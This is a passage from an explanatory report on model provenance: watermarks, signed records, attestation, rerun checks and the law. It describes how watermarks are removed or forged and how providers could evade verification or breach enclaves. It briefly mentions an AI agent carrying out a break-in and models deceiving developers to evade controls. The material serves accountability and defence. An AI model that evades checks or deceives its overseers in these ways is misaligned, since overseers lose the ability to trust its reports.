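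Some keys produce more false positives than others, partly because of common phrases. An unlucky green-list key might make "the" green whenever it follows "of", which would give almost every English text extra green tokens. Around 10% of green-list keys had a false-positive rate above 1.5% on ordinary web text. Keys for textGrain did better, but 4.5% still exceeded that rate on the worst dataset. Dao and colleagues had to rebuild textGrain from OpenAI's technical report because the real detector is not public.

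The results for SynthID-Text were worse. Its main detector has no formula for the cut-off, so the user sets it by running the detector on a sample of unmarked text. When Dao and colleagues set the cut-off using web pages, the detector worked well on similar web pages. On unmarked Python code, all 1,000 keys exceeded the limit, and the average key wrongly flagged more than a third of the samples. The error rate also rose when the sample and the tested text came from different years.

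These results give an investigator reason to ask what kind of text a company used to set its detector's cut-off before relying on a match. They don't show that Claude's or Gemini's detector has the same fault. Dao and colleagues suspect that Google uses this version but can't confirm it, and a company could set separate cut-offs for code.

Dao and colleagues recommend a much stricter cut-off for important decisions. For a target of 1%, the detector would flag a text only if its calculated chance of a false match was below 0.0025%. In their tests, this removed the bad keys for every method with a formula for the cut-off. On 1,000-token texts, their version of textGrain still detected 99.9% of marked passages, while a simpler SynthID-Text detector fell from 97.8% to 93.4%. The losses were larger on short texts. The stricter cut-off does not work for SynthID-Text's main detector, and Dao and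 colleagues advise against using such detectors where a false accusation would do serious harm.

Unlike watermark detection, FlashProve mostly errs by rejecting honest replies rather than accepting false ones, so a single valid proof is much stronger evidence than a single watermark match.

### Editing and translation

A watermark survives copying and pasting because it is part of the wording, but editing can quickly make it harder to detect. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detection rate dropped to 17% when 25% of the words changed.

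The drop is so steep because each token's score also depends on the tokens before it. Both textGrain and SynthID-Text use the four preceding tokens, according to Dao and colleagues, so changing one token spoils its own score and those of the next four. If someone changes a random quarter of the tokens, the chance that a given token and the four before it are all unchanged is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. In the 200-token example, the expected green count would drop from 130 to about 107, and the z-score from 4.2 to 1.0.

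The location of the edits matters as well as their number. If someone replaced one block of 50 tokens and left the other 150 alone, the z-score would still be about 3.1. A method that used only one preceding token would be less affected by scattered edits, but common word pairs would cause more false alarms.

Paraphrasing and translation also weaken the mark substantially, as Nemecek and colleagues found in earlier research on this family of watermarks. A person who wants to remove the mark can rewrite the text. After Claude's watermark launched, a tool that supposedly removed it collected more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

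Translation can also add a watermark. If someone writes a threatening letter in Polish and asks Claude to translate it, the English version carries Claude's watermark because Claude chose every English word. The match would be correct, but it wouldn't mean that Claude came up with the threat. Anthropic says its watermark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

### Forged and misleading marks

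Anyone who obtains a provider's key could add the provider's watermark to their own text. Without the key, a forger might learn part of the pattern by studying a large amount of watermarked text. A public detector would make this easier, since the forger could keep adjusting a text until it passed. Stellman explains that labs tightly control their detectors and keys. OpenAI says it restricts its detector because of the risk of missed watermarks and false alarms.

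The simplest way to mislead an investigator is to edit a watermarked reply, which doesn't require the watermark key. In one version of the Pillbox case, the model writes "every six hours" and someone changes "six" to "two". If the reply is 200 tokens long, this affects the scores of at most five tokens, so the z-score barely changes. The altered reply still carries the provider's watermark, so it looks as if the provider's model gave the dangerous advice. If the service always picks the top token, a proof could show that the model didn't produce the altered reply.

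A watermark has one advantage over a proof, because a strong watermark in a long text is some evidence that the model composed the wording, though the user may still have supplied the ideas. If a user asks a model to repeat a dangerous sentence, a proof of the reply will be valid, but the watermark will be weak or absent, since a model that copies a sentence has almost no choice of words.

Outsiders also can't check what else a text mark contains. Anthropic says Claude's mark carries no information about the user. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could secretly give each customer a different key and trace a text to a customer by seeing which key matched. They have no evidence that any company does this, but no outside test could rule it out. They call for independent audits of how companies assign keys.

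### Signed content records

The main standard for signed records comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Its records, called Content Credentials, can accompany images, video, audio and some documents. AI companies, camera makers and photo-editing programs use them.

A signed content record contains a hash of the file's contents and statements about the file, such as what software made it and whether AI was involved. The company behind the software signs the record with its private key. A certificate links that key to the company, much as a website's certificate links the site's key to its domain name. If someone alters the file or the statements, the hash or signature no longer matches.

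The standard has fields for the name and version of the software that made the record, and for the tool that carried out each recorded step. A company could use these fields to name an exact model version, but actual records may be vaguer. For example, Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* describes the company's records as notes that a file may have been made or processed with Claude. Anyone can look for one of these records with Anthropic's free checker.

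A provider can run a cheap model and sign a record that names an expensive one, so even a record with an exact version number is only as trustworthy as the provider that signed it. Such a record may be enough for an investigator who already trusts the provider, but one who suspects the provider of lying about its model learns little from the record.

Records are also easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, screenshots and changes of file format among the causes. Anyone can also delete a record on purpose. So OpenAI began adding SynthID watermarks to its images alongside the signed records in May 2026, and extended the watermarks to audio in July. The watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot, but the record, if it survives, gives more detail. When OpenAI's public checking tool finds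 neither in an image, that does not rule out OpenAI as the source.

Signed records are least useful for the replies that FlashProve covers. When someone copies a chatbot's answer into an email, the record has no file to stay attached to. A provider could sign each reply and send the signature separately, but the user would have to keep both.

### The laws behind the marks

The European Union's AI Act is the main reason for the new text watermarks. Article 50 requires companies that provide generative AI to make its output detectable by machine as AI-generated. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026 and covers text, images, audio and video. Anthropic and the Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright* both note that the Act includes a transition period for systems launched before that date.

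Silicon Canals explains that there is no single EU watermark, so companies can choose their methods. It also says that businesses and other professional users have a narrower duty than providers. They must tell people about AI content in cases such as deepfakes and texts on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by August, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Signatories can use watermarks as one marking method, and they commit to providing a way to detect their marks. Information Age reports an exception for "very short text", where statistical watermarks are hard to detect. The rule requires only that people can tell AI content from other content, so a company can comply without identifying which model wrote a text.

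California's AI Transparency Act requires more detail but doesn't cover text. It applies to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. Where technically feasible and reasonable, they must put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio. The disclosure must give the provider's name, the system's name and version number, the time and date, and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved the law's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU rule.

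The version number in a Californian disclosure could help an investigator narrow the list of candidate models, but it identifies a product and may stay the same when the weights change. The company also supplies the number itself, and nothing in the disclosure proves it is correct.

China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025. They cover text as well as images, audio and video, and require two kinds of label. The first must be noticeable to people, such as a line of text or a spoken notice. The second goes in the file's metadata and includes the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. Online platforms must check uploaded files for the metadata and label the posts accordingly. The reference number could lead an investigator to the provider's log of the request, which may be more useful than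 a model name.

### Using the three methods together

The table compares the three methods. The figures for FlashProve come from Anthropic's tests with requests of up to 1,024 tokens in batches of 24.

| | Text watermark | Signed content record | Proof of inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | Did this company's model probably help to write the text? | What did the signer state about this file? | Do these committed weights give this output for this input? |
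| What the investigator must hold | Usually a few hundred tokens, and access to a detector | The file with its record attached | The full input, the reply, the earlier commitment and the proof |
| What the provider must do | Add the mark in advance and offer a detector | Sign the file when making it | Publish a commitment, keep records and make the proof |
| Survival after copying | Survives copying and light edits, but not a rewrite | Often lost in uploads, screenshots and format changes | A separate file, valid only for the exact text |
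| Precision about version | Usually a company or a family of models | As precise as the signer chooses | One exact set of weights |
| Who must be trusted | Whoever holds the key and runs the detector | The signer | Whoever links the commitment to a product, and the makers of the checking program |
| Cost | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | About 9 seconds on an H100 and 19 MB |

A watermark is most useful at the start of an investigation. Suppose an anonymous health website publishes a 400-token article that recommends a dangerous dose of paracetamol. An investigator asks three companies to run their detectors, and one company finds its watermark. If each detector has a 1% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one of the three would flag an unmarked article is about 3%, so the match is a good lead but not conclusive.

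The company then searches its logs for similar text and finds the original reply, along with the app and the prompt that produced it. Comparing the reply with the article shows whether anyone changed the dose. If the model wrote the dangerous dose, a proof can establish which version wrote it. With the watermark, the investigator doesn't have to ask every AI company to search its logs, and the proof lets them verify the version without trusting the company.

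In July 2026, Hugging Face had detailed records of a break-in but could not tell whose model was behind it. A watermark could in principle have pointed to OpenAI, but OpenAI had not yet launched its text watermark. An attacking agent also leaves behind mostly commands and code, where watermarks are weakest. To detect one, Hugging Face would have needed a long stretch of ordinary prose from the agent, such as a plan or a report.

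A signed record could connect the two steps with little extra work. The provider could sign a note with each reply, containing hashes of the input and the reply, the time, and the commitment to the weights. The user keeps the note, and nobody makes a proof unless there is a dispute. The provider could then not claim that the reply came from someone else or that it was using a different version that day. If it had named the wrong commitment, it usually could not make a proof of the whole reply.

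FlashProve currently works poorly with watermarks. The watermarks in Claude and ChatGPT depend on random choices between tokens, so most watermarked replies, except very short ones, would fail FlashProve's strict test and would have to be checked with the looser one.

A future system could solve this by including the watermark in the proof. The provider would commit to its watermark key as well as its weights, and prove that the key selected each token. SynthID-Text also draws its candidates at random, so the provider would have to fix those draws in advance, as Sable does with a number from the user. The key would stay secret, as the weights do now. Customers could check that their proofs all referred to the same committed key, which would rule out the secret customer keys that Nemecek and colleagues describe.

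## What other ways are there to check which model ran?

Several other checks are already in use or close to it, and most need far less computation than a FlashProve proof. A provider can run the model on hardware that certifies which software it is running, let a trusted party repeat the calculation, or attach a small record of the model's internal numbers to each reply. If the provider won't do any of these, a customer can still test the answers statistically. Each method either requires more trust than a zero-knowledge proof or gives a weaker guarantee.

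### Certificates signed by the hardware

Hardware attestation uses an enclave, a protected environment whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how it works. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software it is loading and signs the hashes with a secret key. The customer's program compares these hashes with the ones published for the provider's code, and sends the prompt only if they match.

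Large models run mainly on GPUs, so the protection has to cover them too. Some GPUs, including Nvidia's H100, have it built in. Early enclaves had little memory and needed specially written programs, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, but newer ones can run ordinary server software.

A certificate can cover parts of a service that a proof of inference does not cover. If a provider runs its safety filter inside the enclave and later loosens it, the hashes change, but FlashProve proofs would stay valid. Attestation also works with long conversations and ordinary floating-point models.

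In return, the customer has to trust the chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that certificates mean nothing if the signing key leaks. The AI company Cohere's *Security Model* lists other remaining risks, such as side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues like timing, and attacks by someone with deep physical access to the hardware. Physical access is a particular concern when the provider is the suspect, because the provider may own the machines.

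### Modelwrap and the missing weights

An ordinary certificate does not identify the model. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells private inference, points out that the hardware measures what the enclave contains at launch, but the server loads the weights from disk afterwards. A provider could start the software it promised and then load a cheaper model.

Tinfoil's Modelwrap closes this gap in three steps:

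1. Modelwrap packs the weights into a read-only disk image, divides it into 4-kilobyte blocks and builds a hash tree over them. The 32-byte top hash is the commitment.
2. Tinfoil puts the top hash in the enclave's start-up settings. The hardware measures these settings along with the software, so the certificate covers the hash.
3. When the server reads the weights, a Linux feature called dm-verity checks every block against the top hash. If even one bit is wrong, the server gets an error instead of the data.

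Android phones have used the same feature since 2013 to detect changes to their system software.

For a public model, anyone can download the weights, run Modelwrap and compare the top hash with the one in the certificate. For a secret model, customers can see only that the weights haven't changed. Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture* says the company also records its measurements in a public log that allows new entries but no edits, like the register of commitments an auditor would want.

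Modelwrap adds little overhead. One 32-byte hash per 4,096-byte block increases storage by about 0.8%. Packing Kimi K2, a 554 GB model, took 13 minutes, about a third of the time FlashProve needs to commit to the much smaller Maverick. Loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer, but this normally happens only when the server starts. Once the weights are in GPU memory, replies come at full speed, but dm-verity no longer checks the weights and would not detect a change to them.

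### Private inference at OpenAI and Anthropic

Apple, Google and Meta already use enclaves to run AI models, according to *Private AI Clouds Are the Future of Inference*, a post on LessWrong. On 25 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was testing "private inference" with a small group of customers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) reports that the product combines confidential computing with verifiable controls to isolate customers' data while the model runs. It is in alpha and has no published price.

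OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Private Computing* describes the goal as keeping users' data private "even from OpenAI". A related feature, described in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), lets automated systems look for misuse across several conversations without showing the conversations to staff. In neither description does OpenAI promise that customers can check which weights produced their answers. OpenAI would also need something like Modelwrap to offer that.

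Anthropic's 2025 paper with Pattern Labs describes user verification of the software that handles their data as optional. Without it, according to the paper, users must explicitly trust the model's owner. Anthropic's September 2026 offering for businesses deals with storage. It keeps records in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's keys.

Updates are a practical difficulty for such systems. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists them among the challenges in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, along with handling incidents and appeals. Every update changes the hashes, so customers need a reliable way to learn which new hashes to accept. A company that updates its servers every day would give outside reviewers very little time to read the changes.

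### The November incidents at Phala and NEAR AI

Two incidents in November 2026 showed how attestation can fail. Between July and November, the security company Dragos planted unique links and passwords in about two million prompts and watched for anyone using them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had been stealing data from three providers for months without the providers noticing.

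OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the routing service removed three providers, but does not name them. Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) says one was apparently Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. The breached server was in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection, and the attack also depended on breaching a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. Miller thinks the enclave should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly.

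This was Phala's second incident of the year. In June an attacker copied secrets from some customers' machines by changing a script that ran before launch. Phala said the attack did not affect the attestation system.

NEAR AI was running SGLang, a popular open-source program for serving models, inside an enclave when an attacker exploited a flaw in the program to run code on one of the company's servers. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that on 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including confidential ones. The company acknowledges that confidential computing does not protect against vulnerabilities in the software inside the enclave.

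NEAR AI's report is about stolen data, but the same weakness affects model identity. Someone who can run code inside an enclave may be able to change replies or the weights in memory, and a certificate made at launch would not change. FlashProve would usually expose such tampering because it checks the calculation itself.

Volunteers had come close to finding the problem at NEAR AI. teemoon, which makes an Android app for the service, had reviewed dozens of versions of the server software since July. According to Miller, its August reviews noted that some administrative controls had no password. In September it noted that only one other program separated those controls from outside requests. But teemoon missed a flaw in that program and didn't notice that the controls could be used to run code.

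Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, also missed a weakness in the encryption at Venice, a company that resells private inference. An insider could have used the weakness to read customers' answers. Miller says the only professional audit of this software was a 2025 audit of one shared component, and knows of no private inference provider with a bug bounty that covers the software.

FlashProve also relies on code that the person checking a proof may not have read, but less of that code has to be correct than with attestation. The checker depends on the proof system and the checking program, which can stay the same for years. Attestation requires every program in the enclave that can access the model or the reply to be secure, including serving software that changes often.

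### Running the model again

If a trusted party has the weights, it can rerun the model on the recorded input and check whether the reply matches. This takes much less work than a proof, since the checker only needs to run prefill on the finished text. Going by Anthropic's ratio of 72, rerunning 299 requests would take about 39 seconds of GPU time, compared with 48 minutes to prove them. The checker would still need a server big enough for the model.

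*DiFR* measures the size of each disagreement between the provider's tokens and the checker's, because requiring identical tokens would sometimes flag honest providers for rounding differences. The provider and the checker use the same random seed, so they should sample the same tokens apart from rounding. The checker then calculates how far each token in the reply scores below the token chosen in its own run.

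In the egg example, suppose the checker's model scores "7" at 15.001 and "8" at 15.000. A reply of "8" falls short by only 0.001, which rounding could explain. If "80" scored 6, a reply of "80" would fall short by about 9, far too much for rounding. A cheaper model would produce many more of these large gaps than the promised model. In *DiFR*'s tests, 300 tokens of output were enough to detect a switch to 4-bit weights almost perfectly.

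The tolerance lets a dishonest provider choose between tokens with nearly equal scores. If "7" and "8" score nearly the same, for example, rerunning the model on ordinary hardware may not settle a dispute over which one the model produced.

The bigger problem is finding someone to do the checking. Anyone can rerun Llama 4 Maverick, but Anthropic and OpenAI are unlikely to hand their weights to an outsider. If they do the checking themselves, a sceptical customer gains nothing. Running the checker in an enclave would protect the weights, but customers would again have to trust the chip.

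### Small records of the model's activity

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lets the checker compare numbers from the model's last layer, taken just before the model scores the possible next tokens, as well as the words of the reply. For Llama-3.1-8B, storing all of these numbers for 32 tokens would take 262 KB. TOPLOC keeps a record of only the largest ones, which takes 258 bytes.

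The largest numbers are the most useful because rounding affects them least. Small values often result from two large numbers nearly cancelling out, so a tiny change in either can change the result by a large proportion.

TOPLOC saves space by storing a formula instead of the values and their positions. Suppose the two largest values are 20, at position 3, and 30, at position 8. The line y = 14 + 2x passes through both points, so the provider stores only 14 and 2. The checker runs the model, finds its own largest values at positions 3 and 8, and puts those positions into the formula. If the results are close to 20 and 30, the record passes. With a different model, the largest values would probably be at other positions, where the formula would give the wrong numbers. The real system uses a longer formula in a finite number system and allows for small differences.

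Ong and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 10 billion weights. Over thousands of replies, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, and it raised no false alarms when honest runs used different GPUs. That is a strong result, but a few thousand trials without an error can't rule out an error rate of around one in 1,000. The tests also provide little evidence about how well the method works against a provider that deliberately tries to fool the checker.

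Such a provider could cheat by writing the reply with a small model, then running the finished text through the promised model once to make the records. The checker's numbers would match because it would run the same model on the same text. The provider would still save money by avoiding the promised model's slower decode step. To catch this, the checker also has to test whether the promised model would have chosen those tokens, as *DiFR* does.

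A record for a 1,000-token reply takes about 8 KB, less than 1/2,000 the size of a FlashProve proof. A provider could easily keep a record for every reply and have a random sample checked. But the checker needs the model's weights, as with any rerun.

### Test tokens that the provider can't see

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) builds on methods that let a provider run a model on a prompt it can't read, so the user can hide a test in the prompt.

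The user inserts three test tokens at random positions in the prompt. The model's attention settings keep them separate from the real prompt, so they don't affect the answer. A trusted party has already computed and published the scores the model should give after each test token, for this set and many others. The user compares the returned scores with the published ones. The provider doesn't know which tokens are the test, so it can't run the real model only on those.

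Pal and colleagues measured the total difference between the returned scores and the correct ones. The first row of the table gives the largest difference they saw, and the other rows give the smallest.

| What the provider ran | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| The right model, with ordinary rounding differences | 4 | 11 |
| The right model after one extra training step | 471 | 1,090 |
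| The right model stored in 8 bits | 3,499 | 8,746 |
| Another model from the same family | 329,096 | 643,719 |

A cut-off of 15 to 20 separates honest runs from all the others, even those where the model was changed by a single training step on one piece of text. No reader would notice that change in the answers.

The guarantee is weaker than FlashProve's because the test covers only three tokens. A provider that skipped one token of a 100-token prompt would still pass about 97% of the time, though it would save almost no computation. If it skipped half the tokens, it would pass a single check about one time in eight. The method also assumes the weights are public.

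This approach makes most sense for a user who already needs to hide prompts from the provider, because the test tokens add very little work but computing on hidden prompts is slow. Pal and colleagues report that a version of their approach was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method on Llama-2-7B. They published that comparison in February 2026, nine months before FlashProve, so it doesn't show whether their approach is faster than FlashProve.

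### Testing the answers alone

A customer can test a provider's answers without the provider's help. Usually, the customer sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same model. For a closed model, the customer has to use the developer's own service in place of the trusted copy.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that ranks a provider's reply among replies from a trusted copy of the model. For example, the auditor might get one reply from the provider and nine from the trusted copy, then order all ten by a score such as how likely the trusted copy was to write them. If the provider runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to take any of the ten places. If its replies to many prompts bunch towards one end, the provider is probably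 running something else.

A provider can make this much harder by swapping only some replies. The paper describes what the customer then sees as a mixture:

(1 − q) × promised model + q × substitute

Here q is the chance of a swap, which may vary from prompt to prompt. The signal is much weaker when q is small. Suppose the promised model answers "red" 70% of the time when asked to name a colour, and the substitute does so 50% of the time. The table shows how many times an auditor would have to ask to have a 95% chance of noticing the swap and a 5% chance of accusing an honest provider. The last column shows how many FlashProve checks are needed for the same 95% chance of detection if the provider serves the integer model and every swapped reply fails its check.

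| Share of replies swapped | Questions needed | FlashProve checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | about 60 | 1 |
| 10% | about 5,800 | 29 |
| 1% | about 570,000 | 299 |

If a provider swaps a tenth as many replies, the statistical test has to be about 100 times as long, but the series of proofs only about ten times as long. Real tests need fewer questions than this because they use longer answers and more varied prompts, but rarer swaps weaken them in the same way.

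*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined ways a provider might evade such tests, including randomly swapping models, storing the weights less precisely, and recognising well-known test questions. Comparing only the text of replies caught some of these but not others. Tests did better when the API also reported the probability of each token. A tester can then see from one request that "red" had a 50% chance instead of 70%, but the provider can stop reporting these probabilities.

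In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin at Stanford tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models by comparing their answers with those from the weights Meta had released. The answers from 11 endpoints did not match. The test needed only about ten replies per prompt on average, and typically caught about 77% of the changes they tried it on.

A test like this reacts to anything that changes the answers, including rounding, a hidden instruction or a faulty setting, so the result doesn't show that 11 hosts were cheating. The June experiment with Gemini on OpenRouter had the same problem.

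The Dragos study found one seller that adds about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. A statistical test would probably flag that seller even if it ran the right weights. The study also found a router that forwarded some requests to a marketplace of other sellers, and The Hacker News reports that its customers weren't told. Tracing the route of a request can reveal this kind of forwarding, but not which model answered. OpenRouter is now checking its network paths for such forwarding.

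A model's writing style is another clue. In 2025 Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a program to tell whether a text came from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek, and it was right 97.1% of the time. This could help an investigator who has a long text and no idea which model wrote it. It is less useful to a customer who suspects they were given a cheaper version of the same model, or one trained to imitate it. Asking the model for its name is no better, because a hidden instruction can tell it what to answer.

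### Which check suits which user today

A customer of an unknown reseller should start with statistical tests. The customer can run them without the reseller's permission, and they work well if the reseller substitutes another model for every reply. A failed test may not prove fraud, but it is enough reason to change resellers.

A business that pays a host to run an open model can ask for attestation with something like Modelwrap, which is available now and covers every request. The business should find out who has reviewed the software inside the enclave and check that its own program rejects a bad certificate. For extra assurance, it could rerun a few hundred requests each month on a copy of the model and compare the replies. Compact records like TOPLOC's would make those comparisons more precise.

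An enclave is probably the best option for an auditor testing a closed model, as in Google DeepMind's double-blind test. In June, Tinfoil (2026) described a similar "clean room" that gives both sides evidence of exactly what ran. The developer could then use the same commitment on its live servers.

A developer worried about intruders can rerun its own replies on machines it trusts, so a zero-knowledge proof would add little.

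FlashProve has an advantage over other methods when the weights are secret and the person asking trusts neither the provider's chips nor any third party to check for them. An investigator could then verify one disputed reply and pass the same proof to others who trust nobody involved. Until recently, the amount of computation was a strong argument against this. MIRI wrote that zero-knowledge proofs slow inference by several orders of magnitude, but FlashProve's overhead is 72 to 94 times, just under two orders of magnitude. A minute of GPU time is worth using to prove a short reply from a secret model when that reply could decide who is to blame for an injury.

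## What does the law require, and would a proof count as evidence?

None of the main AI laws in Europe, California or New York requires a provider to prove which model produced a reply, and few require anyone to record the exact model version. A FlashProve proof exists only if the provider kept the necessary records and used them to make one. Its value to an investigator therefore depends on legal duties to record, retain and disclose.

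Five sets of rules matter most. The EU's AI Act has one set for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and another for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the developers of the largest models. The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm caused by defective products, including software.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Must anyone identify the exact model version? | Can anyone go beyond the company's word? |
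|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | The documentation must give the system's version, but not a fingerprint of the weights | Yes, authorities can demand documents and logs |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | No, though a voluntary code asks for the model's name after an incident | Yes, the European Commission can test the model |
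| SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Not in incident reports | The law sets out no way to check |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not in incident reports | The law sets out no way to check |
| Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | No, but a court can order a company to disclose its records | Yes, and a court can presume a defect if the company withholds evidence |

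### Logs and incident reports under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must automatically log events while it runs, and the logs must help people spot risks and major changes to the system. For most systems, though, the Act does not list the prompt, the reply or the model version among the things to record. The company that sells the system must keep its technical documentation for ten years but can delete the logs after six months.

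Technical standards could fill in those details. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one standard for the high-risk rules, on quality management. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that this delay is one reason lawmakers postponed the rules, in an amendment that got final approval in June. The rules will now apply to uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Pillbox, the imaginary health app whose user took a dangerous dose of paracetamol, might fall into the later group if it counts as a medical device.

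Once the rules apply, the seller of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone may have died because of it. The seller must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This would stop Pillbox's maker from quietly correcting its dosing table. It might not stop the separate company that provides the model from retiring the weights, because the duty falls on the seller.

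For general-purpose models, the Commission can demand documents, test a model through its API or by other technical means, and appoint independent experts to run the tests. It can fine a company, including for misleading answers, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are probably broad enough to let it request a proof of inference. But without an earlier commitment to a specific model, the Commission would be testing whichever model the company presented and could not tell whether customers had used the same one.

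The developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the Commission. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes further than the Act. Companies that sign it agree to name the model involved, describe the inputs and outputs that led to the harm, and keep this information for at least five years. The code comes closer than any other current rule to preserving what a proof needs, although it lets companies identify the model by product name alone.

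### Incident reports in California and New York

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to a California Legislature analysis. The RAISE Act sets the ordinary deadline at 72 hours. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lists four items for the state's reporting form: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack lists the same four, and neither list includes the model's name or version.

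Few incidents would reach these forms anyway. In the bill text from the New York State Senate, a critical safety incident means one of four things:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
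- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

One Pillbox user with liver damage would not qualify under SB 53. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the 2026 OpenAI hack either. State senator Scott Wiener considers that gap a mistake.

Both laws also apply to companies that train very large models. They don't cover hosts that only run other developers' models, even though these hosts have a motive to substitute a cheaper model.

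Under the RAISE Act, a developer must publish a report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they decide which changes are substantial, so there may be no public record of smaller updates. If a developer redacts part of a published document, it must keep the full text for five years, but the Act does not require it to keep prompts, replies or old weights.

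Under the RAISE Act, New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on 17 November the state's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the Act. The Act bans false statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own safety frameworks. A false statement about which version wrote one harmful reply might fall outside this ban.

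Injured people cannot sue under the Act, and a large developer can still argue that someone else caused the harm. A proof could help test that argument, for example if a developer claimed that a hacker had altered a reply. The public would probably not see the result, because incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law. New York will publish only combined, anonymous figures, starting in 2028. California's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027.

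### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The Pillbox user would have a better chance under the Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The user could sue Pillbox's maker, and perhaps the model provider as the maker of a defective component. The companies might reply that a wrong dose is information, which the directive does not treat as a product, just as it does not treat the text of an e-book as one. Courts have yet to decide whether a chatbot's answers fall under this exclusion.

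The user has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. But once the claim looks plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence. If a company doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A court can also presume a defect if the user shows that one is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

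These rules give a provider a reason not to hide a damaging record, because under the directive a provider that withholds a log could lose the case. Without them, a provider whose model wrote the dangerous dose might prefer to say that it had lost the log.

But a company only has to disclose evidence it has. A provider that never logged the reply, or deleted the log after six months, may have nothing to disclose. People can generally bring claims for up to ten years after a product goes on the market, so most of the records could be gone by the time someone sues.

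It is less clear whether a court could order a provider to make a proof. According to the directive's introduction, evidence can include documents that a company creates by compiling or classifying what it already has. Making a proof from a stored record seems similar, though a provider could object that it involves a new calculation. American courts are less likely to order a proof, because a party to a lawsuit usually has to hand over only documents that already exist.

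The applicable law can also depend on the model version. If the provider released its model in November 2026, the claim falls under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. A substantial update in January 2027 could count as a new product under the new directive. A proof against a dated commitment would show which version gave the advice.

### How an American court might treat a proof

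Suppose the Pillbox case reaches a US federal court. The provider offers a proof that its model's top choice was "six", and argues that someone later changed the word to "two".

The judge would first ask whether the files are what the provider says they are. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can authenticate a record by describing the system that made it and showing that the system gives accurate results. Since 2017, Rule 902 has also allowed a qualified person to certify electronic records in writing, including copies whose hashes match the original. The log, the commitment and the proof should be fairly easy to authenticate, but authenticating them would not show that the log was complete.

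Establishing what the proof means would be harder. Jurors can't interpret a 19 MB file of hashes, so an expert would have to explain it. Rule 702 requires the provider to show that the expert's method is more likely than not to be reliable. Judges usually consider the factors from *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court case: whether people have tested and reviewed the method, how often it gives wrong results, whether standards govern its use, and whether specialists accept it.

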